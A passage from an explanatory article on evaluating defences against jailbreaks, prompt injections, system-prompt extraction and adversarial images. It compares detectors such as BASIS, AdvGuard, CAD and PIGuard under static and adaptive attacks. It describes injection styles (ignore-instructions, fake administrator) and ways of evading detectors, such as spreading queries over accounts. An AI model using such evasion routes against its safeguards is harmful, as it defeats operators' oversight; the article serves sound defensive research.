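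The two matrices don't contain ρ, which is easy to measure badly. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards as combined systems, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member alone. They also estimated each pair's attack success rate by testing its members separately and counting the requests on which both failed. These estimates were 7 to 9 percentage points too low. For a six-member stack, the estimate was 47% and the measured rate was 57%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between the members.

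Chance could explain much of the gap for the pairs. Each separate test used a new random search, and two searches don't succeed on exactly the same requests even when there is no defence. The undefended success rate was 74%, and the correlation between repeated runs was 0.62. With these values, the formula gives 67% as the share of requests on which both runs succeed, so the estimate for a pair of defences that did nothing would be seven points too low. To measure ρ, testers should score both defences on the same prompts.

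Interactions between safeguards did matter for harmless prompts. The full stack of seven refused 83 of 100, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own.

### High off-diagonal cells and weak defences

Uniformly high off-diagonal attack success rates do not necessarily show that attacks transfer well from one defence to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a simpler explanation in their own grid. Unusually, its rows list the defence that each genetic search tried to beat, and its columns list the defence that then received the resulting prompts. The table shows part of the grid, with values giving the percentage of 100 prompts that succeeded. The likelihood filter blocks improbable text.

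| Search aimed at | Likelihood filter | Mid-layer probe | Priming prompt | Aggregator | Guard model | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 68 | 68 | 71 | 58 | 2 | 68 |
| Mid-layer probe | 73 | 73 | 72 | 49 | 2 | 73 |
| Priming prompt | 73 | 73 | 79 | 64 | 1 | 73 |
| Aggregator | 74 | 59 | 61 | 60 | 1 | 74 |
| Guard model | 78 | 77 | 76 | 55 | 3 | 78 |
| No defence | 76 | 75 | 68 | 54 | 1 | 76 |

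Prompts optimised against the aggregator succeed 74% of the time both against the likelihood filter and with no defence, so their success against the filter didn't depend on transfer. The filter's column is identical to the undefended one because the filter blocked none of the prompts. Four of the seven safeguards passed at least 770 of the 800 prompts straight to the model.

One way to summarise such a grid is to split each cell into parts:

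cell = overall mean + row effect + column effect + remainder

A row or column effect is the mean of that row or column minus the overall mean. In the full grid, the defence being scored (the column) explains 97.7% of the variance and the search (the row) explains 0.7%. Much of this gap comes from the guard model's near-zero column, and without it the figures are 66.7% and 8.5%. The remaining variance includes any benefit from attacking the defence that the search targeted. That benefit was small, with attack success averaging 71.7% on the diagonal and 69.5% off it when the guard model is excluded. All these figures come from a single run on one weakly protected model.

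In X's matrix, by contrast, the columns explain 8% of the variance, the rows under 1% and the remainder 91%, mostly because the diagonal is so high. The remainder is 92% in Y's matrix, even though Y transfers far better. The shares don't show this difference because they are fractions of each matrix's own total variance, and Y's cells vary only about a tenth as much as X's. A variance decomposition therefore can't rank two defences, though it can identify what makes the cells in a matrix differ.

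The undefended column is more useful for ranking defences. Subtracting a defence's cells from it gives the reduction in attack success, which was 9 to 24 points for the aggregator and zero for the likelihood filter.

Testing the attacks without either defence can also reverse a ranking based on detection rates. On the better-protected Llama-2, the mid-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, and a detector that looks for unusual tokens blocked 295. But nearly all the prompts the probe blocked would have failed anyway, while the token detector blocked many that would have succeeded.

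### When every cell is high

Qin and colleagues developed BASIS, a system that includes a probe that detects injections from how a language model divides its attention between the developer's instruction and the data. They trained a separate probe on each of six types of injection, tested each probe on all six, and repeated this for four combinations of task and prompt wording. All 144 cells in the published grid had an AUROC of 1.000.

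Because AUROC could not distinguish the cells, the researchers also calculated log-loss, which penalises a probe for giving the right answer a low probability. An attack scored at 0.6 adds 0.51 to the total, and one scored at 0.99 adds 0.01, even if both score higher than every harmless input. Log-loss was low in every off-diagonal cell and lowest for a probe trained on all six types.

A grid like this may mean that the detector generalises. It could also mean that all the attacks share one trait, or that the harmless inputs are too easy to tell apart from attacks.

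All six injection types end with the same sentence, which tells the model to output nothing else, although one type tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, another pretends that the task is already finished, and another claims to come from an administrator. The training data for a probe trained on any one type therefore includes the ending used by the other five. Nearly all of the injections also come after the task text. To check whether these similarities matter, testers could delete the shared sentence, move the injection into the middle of the text, confirm that the injection still works, and run the same probes again. A sharp fall in AUROC would mean that the probes had relied on the shared ending or position.

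AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract hidden instructions, is designed to rely on a trait that attacks share, the similarity between their queries. It links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session, and a neural network then classifies the graph using only the strength and arrangement of the links. Its 99.98% average on families left out of training is a good result for attacks that send many similar queries, as all four families may do.

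The right test for AdvGuard is a family of attacks that avoids sending similar queries from one account, either by rewriting every query to look different or by spreading the queries over several accounts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* acknowledges that very short sessions and highly varied queries may escape the graph stage, and it excludes attackers who work across accounts. A separate classifier checks individual queries for explicit attempts to extract the system prompt, so testers would need to report results for each stage.

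Harmless data that is easy to classify can produce the same perfect grid. In the BASIS experiments, clean inputs are ordinary task texts with nothing inserted, so a probe could succeed by flagging any instruction in the data. Testers can check this by adding harmless texts that contain instructions, such as an email asking its recipient to reply with one word, and measuring how many the probe flags.

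Other results also suggest that the BASIS test was easy. The probe needed only 100 training examples to reach an AUROC of about 1.0 on one of the tasks. Attention Tracker also averaged 1.000 on all six language models in the main comparison, but it scored at most 0.62 on AgentDojo in the grid of hidden injections from the previous section. Since both detectors are perfect on the BASIS test, it can't show which is better.

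AdvGuard scored lower on harder harmless data. It raised no false alarms in the leave-one-family-out test, but it flagged 3.4% of harmless queries when the researchers mixed attacks from all four families into real WildChat conversations. With nine harmless queries for every attack, about one alarm in four was false.

The best evidence of generality would be a high score on an attack family that lacks the suspected trait, tested with difficult harmless data, where a simpler detector fails. AgentDojo would be a good extra column for BASIS, which already has some evidence in its favour from outside the six templates. Qin and colleagues used GCG and AutoDAN to search for injections that would evade the detection probe, and the full system still blocked all 99 that took control of the model. It did less well when GCG targeted a second probe, which predicts whether the model will obey an injection.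 In that test, 24.0% of attacks succeeded despite the defence, compared with 0.6% of ordinary injections.

### How uncertain is each cell?

If a detector catches 95 of 100 test attacks, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100) = 0.95 ± 0.043

or about four points either way. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate near 0% and 100%, runs from 89% to 98%. Cells nearer 50% are less certain, so with 100 attacks X's 60% on B is accurate only to within about ten points.

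At that sample size, Y's lead of 72 to 60 on B could be due to chance. If each detector faced its own 100 attacks, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 25 points. Testing both on the same attacks can give a clearer answer, because attacks that both catch or both miss provide no evidence about which is better. Suppose Y catches 15 attacks that X misses, and X catches 3 that Y misses. McNemar's test, which uses only these 18 attacks, gives a p-value of 0.008. If the counts were 34 and 22, the lead would still be 12 points, but the p-value would be about 0.14.

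Overlapping confidence intervals can hide a real difference. Attack success was 65% with Alotaibi and Ahmed's aggregator (interval 59% to 70%) and 74% for the undefended model (interval 69% to 79%). But 43 attempts succeeded only without the aggregator and 15 succeeded only with it, a difference with a p-value of 0.0003.

An average over several cells is less precise than it would be if the tests were independent. Cells in the same column share test attacks, so an unusually hard sample lowers every score in the column. Cells in the same row share a trained copy of the defence, so one bad training run lowers the whole row. If every attack family starts from the same harmful requests, scores in different columns are also correlated. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's statistical model, the choice of request accounts for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeds.

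The loss of precision can be large. If m cells use the same n requests and every pair of cells has correlation r, their average is about as precise as

m × n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent tests. Leaving out the guard model, the average correlation between two safeguards' results on the same requests was 0.585. At that correlation, six cells with 100 requests each are worth about 153 independent tests, not 600.

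Researchers can account for the shared requests by bootstrapping. They draw requests at random with replacement, recalculate the averages each time and see how much they vary. Each draw should keep all of a request's results together, across every cell and both defences. Bootstrapping doesn't capture differences between training runs, so researchers should also retrain each copy with several seeds and check whether Y still beats X.

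## Does a good score on unseen attacks show that a defence is robust?

A good score on unseen attacks does not show that a defence is robust, because the testers choose the attack method for every column without regard to the defence. A real attacker can study the defence and look for an attack that gets past it. High off-diagonal scores make it less likely that a defence has only memorised its training attacks, but they don't show how badly it could do against someone trying to beat it.

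### Why the worst column is optimistic

Suppose an attacker may change each image within some limit. The true worst-case error counts an image as a failure if any allowed change would fool the classifier. An attack program finds only some of those changes, so the error it causes can't be higher than the true figure and may be much lower. For any grid of attacks that stay within the limit,

error in the worst column ≤ error if the attacker picks the best tested attack for each image ≤ true worst-case error

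*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its true adversarial loss and the loss measured with that attack. Testing on more images doesn't reduce this gap, because the error measured with a fixed attack is too low on average, unlike ordinary test error, which is right on average.

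The same applies to detectors. In the invented matrix, defence Y, trained on A, does worst on C, missing 35% of attacks. An attacker who can use C will therefore get at least 35% of attacks through, and the miss rate could be much higher for an attack that the matrix doesn't include.

Uesato and colleagues retested published defences with stronger attacks and found that accuracy could fall sharply. On CIFAR-10, the PixelDefend defence was 75% accurate under the kind of attack its developers used, compared with 47% for an adversarially trained classifier. The stronger attack reversed their ranking, cutting PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10% but leaving the adversarially trained classifier's just under 47%.

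Averaging the columns doesn't show that a defence is robust, because attackers don't pick their attacks at random. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

Running each attack from scratch against each trained copy gives a better measure of robustness, but a defence can still score well without being robust. Researchers developed the existing attacks, and chose their default settings, by testing them on earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues warn that these attacks may work poorly or fail altogether on a new defence, even if it has many weaknesses.

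### What the argument assumes about the attacker

The gap between the grid's scores and the lower, true worst case depends on what the attacker knows, what they can do and how long they can keep trying. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method but doesn't have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the trained detector. A grid of stored attacks made on an undefended model represents the zero-knowledge attacker.

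Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a long-standing rule in security called Kerckhoffs' principle. The principle allows a small secret, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by sending queries. The secret key in Kaul and colleagues' prime-rounding detector would have to meet both conditions.

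They also assume an attacker with unlimited patience, which is right for estimating the worst case but less realistic for a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message. A defence that makes attacks more expensive may be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it, but its developers should then report the cost of an attack as well as the success rate.

The attacker's abilities need limits, since someone who can rewrite the classifier's weights can defeat any defence. Developers should state which attacks they claim their defence withstands. If they claim protection against changes with an L2 norm of at most 1.5, an attack that uses a larger change doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the claim is too narrow to be useful.

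### Retests of published defences

Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors of adversarial images, taken from the first seven papers on the subject rather than chosen for weakness. Six did much worse than their developers had believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker using a strong published attack. Against a perfect-knowledge attacker, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

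Two of the ten detectors did very well on the diagonal. Trained on the CW attack on MNIST digits, they caught 98.5% and 98% of new CW examples. Both also transferred to a slightly different attack: after training on attacks that aimed for any wrong label, they could detect attacks that aimed for a particular one.

When the attacks took these two detectors into account, they succeeded every time. That success rate alone doesn't mean much, because the attacks could change an image by any amount. The size of the change is more informative, and the detectors raised the average L2 change needed only from 2.05 for the undefended classifier to 2.26 and 2.31.

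Retests of language-model defences have had similar results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, but the paper's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### An image detector tested both ways

Few papers report both transfer to unseen attacks and resistance to adaptive ones for the same defence. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report both for their detector of adversarial images. The detector uses a vision-language model to score how well each image matches 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and food, then looks for unusual patterns in the scores.

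The table gives AUROC on two collections of photographs. The "detector-aware" attacks are designed to fool both the detector and the vision-language model. The Flow attack bends the image slightly.

| Images | Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained only on PGD | Detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.989 | – | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flow | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.769 |
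| STL-10 | PGD | 0.980 | – | 0.860 |
| STL-10 | CW | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.814 |
| STL-10 | Flow | 0.995 | 0.923 | 0.841 |

Every score falls further under the detector-aware attack than under an attack that is only unfamiliar. On CIFAR-10, Flow rates a random harmless image as more suspicious than a random attacked one 0.1% of the time when it is trained and tested on the same attack, 3.4% when it is trained on PGD alone, and 23.1% under the detector-aware attack.

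These drops would matter more at a strict threshold. If scores followed the normal distributions used earlier for the two-feature detector, the three AUROC values for CW on CIFAR-10 would correspond to detection rates of about 92%, 31% and 11% at a 1% false-positive rate.

The off-diagonal scores also didn't predict which attack would do more damage once the attacks took the detector into account. On CIFAR-10, the detector transferred better to Flow than to CW but did worse against detector-aware Flow than detector-aware CW. On STL-10, it transferred better to CW but did worse against detector-aware CW. This could be chance, since there are only two comparisons, the differences are small and the protocols differ.

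### An injection detector tested both ways

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents CAD, a detector for prompt injections against AI agents. CAD scores each sentence in the material an agent retrieves, based on the user's request and the surrounding text, and deletes any that look malicious before the agent reads them.

They tested CAD on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the more complex AgentDyn. CAD's training data came from a language model shown examples from AgentDojo, so AgentDyn is the better test of unfamiliar tasks and attack goals. The static attack is the fixed injection supplied with both benchmarks. The adaptive attacks come from AutoDojo, whose attacker can see how the agent behaves but has no access to CAD's workings or threshold, and can revise each injection task's attack over six rounds.

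The table gives attack success rates in per cent for CAD and some of the ten other defences tested. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model.

| Defence | AgentDojo, static | AgentDojo, adaptive | AgentDyn, static | AgentDyn, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| DataFilter | 12.8 | 33.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| Progent | 7.9 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
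| DRIFT | 2.5 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 9.9 |
| CAD | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 8.6 |

PIGuard and CAD both stop every static attack on AgentDojo, but adaptive attacks succeed more than three times as often against PIGuard as against CAD. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate against PIGuard rises from 0% with static attacks to 56.2% with adaptive ones, not far below the 67.4% with no defence.

CAD holds up much better, but a stronger attack might exceed 8.0%. With no defence, the adaptive attacks do worse than the static one on both benchmarks, so AutoDojo doesn't always find the best available injection. An attacker who knew how CAD worked, or had more than six rounds, might also do better. Two of CAD's three developers helped create AutoDojo, so an independent test would be useful.

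Liu and colleagues then used adversarial training to strengthen CAD. They had a language model reword the malicious instructions in the training data, but did not check whether the new versions fooled the detector. The next table shows how results changed as they gave the reworded examples more weight. "Tasks done" is the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it, and the other columns are attack success rates.

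| Weight on reworded attacks | AgentDojo tasks done | Static | Adaptive | AgentDyn tasks done | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 65.8 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| 0% | 57.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 41.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

On AgentDojo, the static attack never succeeds against any of these versions of CAD, so its results can't distinguish them. A developer with only those results would see the drawbacks of adversarial training and no benefit. The adaptive results show a benefit, with attack success falling from 8.0% to 3.8% at a weight of 1%.

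The lowest attack success rates are also misleading because the agent completes fewer tasks. At a weight of 10%, the AgentDyn agent completes no tasks even when nobody is attacking it, so its low attack success rate is worthless. On AgentDojo, a weight of 5% stops all the adaptive attacks, and the agent still completes 41.7% of its tasks. Liu and colleagues call the drop in completed tasks modest, but it is over a quarter of what the agent completes with the original CAD.

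The task figures for AgentDyn are also noisy. Raising the original CAD's threshold makes it delete fewer sentences, which should help the agent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 36.7% to 23.3%.

### Are adaptive tests too costly and too subjective?

Adaptive testing takes skilled work that a fixed grid of attacks doesn't. Nasr and colleagues regard human testers as the most effective source of attacks tailored to a language-model defence, but they note that large-scale human testing is expensive and that testers differ in ability. This is a good reason to run fixed attacks first. A detector that fails against an attacker who doesn't know it exists will also fail against one who does, so a detector that fails the fixed attacks doesn't need an adaptive test. Developers who can't afford an adaptive test can still publish their results, as long as they don't call the defence robust.

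A more serious problem is that the result depends on the tester's skill. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested adds randomness to the classifier and flags images on which the classifier's answers disagree. The detector caught 60% of the images from their first detector-aware attack. They worked out that the attack was at fault and revised it, and the new version evaded the detector 98% of the time. Testers who stopped at the first result would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

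A successful adaptive attack therefore disproves a claim of robustness, while a failed one is only as convincing as the effort behind it. Carlini and colleagues recommend some checks on that effort:

- Doubling the number of search steps should not raise the success rate.
- Allowing larger changes should raise it, until the classifier does no better than guessing.
- The adaptive attack should do better than any fixed attack.

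AutoDojo fails the last check when there is no defence.

Adaptive results are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, and they caution that their figures don't rank the defences. A fixed grid avoids this problem but can give the wrong ranking. On AgentDojo, PIGuard has a lower attack success rate than Progent under the static attack (0.0% versus 7.9%) but a higher one under the adaptive attacks (26.7% versus 7.8%).

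Using the same adaptive procedure to attack every defence is a reasonable compromise. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran detector-aware attacks against their detector and four alternatives, generating new attacks for each one. On CIFAR-10, their detector averaged an AUROC of 0.793, while the others averaged between 0.656 and 0.693. This is fair evidence that their detector is the best of the five, but it doesn't show that the detector is good enough to rely on.

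### What if most attackers reuse known attacks?

Many attackers copy a published jailbreak without looking at the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defence, and call tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Their view is right for a paper that claims robustness, but too strong for an operator who mostly faces copied attacks and wants to know how many will get through.

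The weighted average used to compare X and Y also works with copied attacks in place of familiar ones and adaptive attacks in place of unfamiliar ones. With the AgentDojo figures, PIGuard lets through fewer attacks than Progent when copies make up more than about 70% of attacks. At 90%, PIGuard lets through about 2.7% of attacks and Progent 7.9%. The adaptive rates may be too low, so the true threshold could be different. The agent also completes fewer of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard (44.5%) than with Progent (62.0%).

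This calculation treats the static success rate as fixed, but it won't stay fixed for long. Once somebody publishes an injection that beats PIGuard, other attackers can copy it, and the old static score no longer measures how often copied attacks succeed. An operator who counts on most attackers copying known attacks therefore needs to watch for new ones and retrain quickly, as Peng and colleagues did with their jailbreak filters.

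### What the diagonal and off-diagonal cells are good for

The diagonal of the matrix, where a defence faces the attack it was trained on, is a good check that training worked. The two detectors that caught at least 98% of CW attacks on MNIST failed this check on CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of attacks meant also flagging 40% of harmless images. Carlini and Wagner could therefore reject them for CIFAR-10 without testing transfer or an adaptive attack.

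Diagonal cells also measure protection against known attacks. This protection is useful when many people are using those attacks, and it is worth rechecking after every update. For this purpose, the test set should contain the attacks now in circulation, in roughly the proportions the operator sees.

Off-diagonal cells can show that a defence depends on some peculiarity of the attacks it was trained on. One low score refutes a claim that the defence stops attacks in general, provided the claim covers that attack. High scores are weaker evidence, especially when the attacks are as similar as PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, which Carlini and colleagues describe as nearly identical apart from the starting point.

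### What a certified guarantee covers

A certified guarantee is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit will alter the classifier's answer on a given image. It covers every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has invented. Proofs and attacks therefore bound the true figure from opposite sides:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the strongest attack tried

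Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 unaltered images. A proof shows that no allowed alteration can fool it on 40 of them, and the strongest attack tried fools it on 35 others. The classifier's worst-case accuracy on these images is then between 40% and 65%. The remaining 25 are undecided because the proof method may be too weak to cover them, or the attack too weak to find an error.

Carlini and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies only to the images that the developers checked, while users care about other images. Developers can estimate how often the proof would succeed on new images from the same source, but that estimate is statistical, like any other test score. A guarantee for small pixel changes also doesn't cover larger ones, warping or fog.

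Certified limits also tend to be small. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the best uncertified defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude higher. Those estimates may be somewhat too high, because the attacks used to produce them could have missed errors.

For text, it is hard to decide what the proof should cover. A limit on pixel changes is easy to write down, but no similar formula covers every way of rewording a malicious instruction. Liu and colleagues also trained CAD on small changes to the numbers that represent each sentence, without checking that any real sentence matched the altered numbers. At a weight of 1%, this reduced adaptive attack success on AgentDojo to 4.2%, close to the 3.8% from training on reworded text. They suggest that certification methods developed for images might therefore work for injections. Such a proof would cover every sentence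 whose numbers fell within the limit, but an attacker could still look for a rewording outside it.
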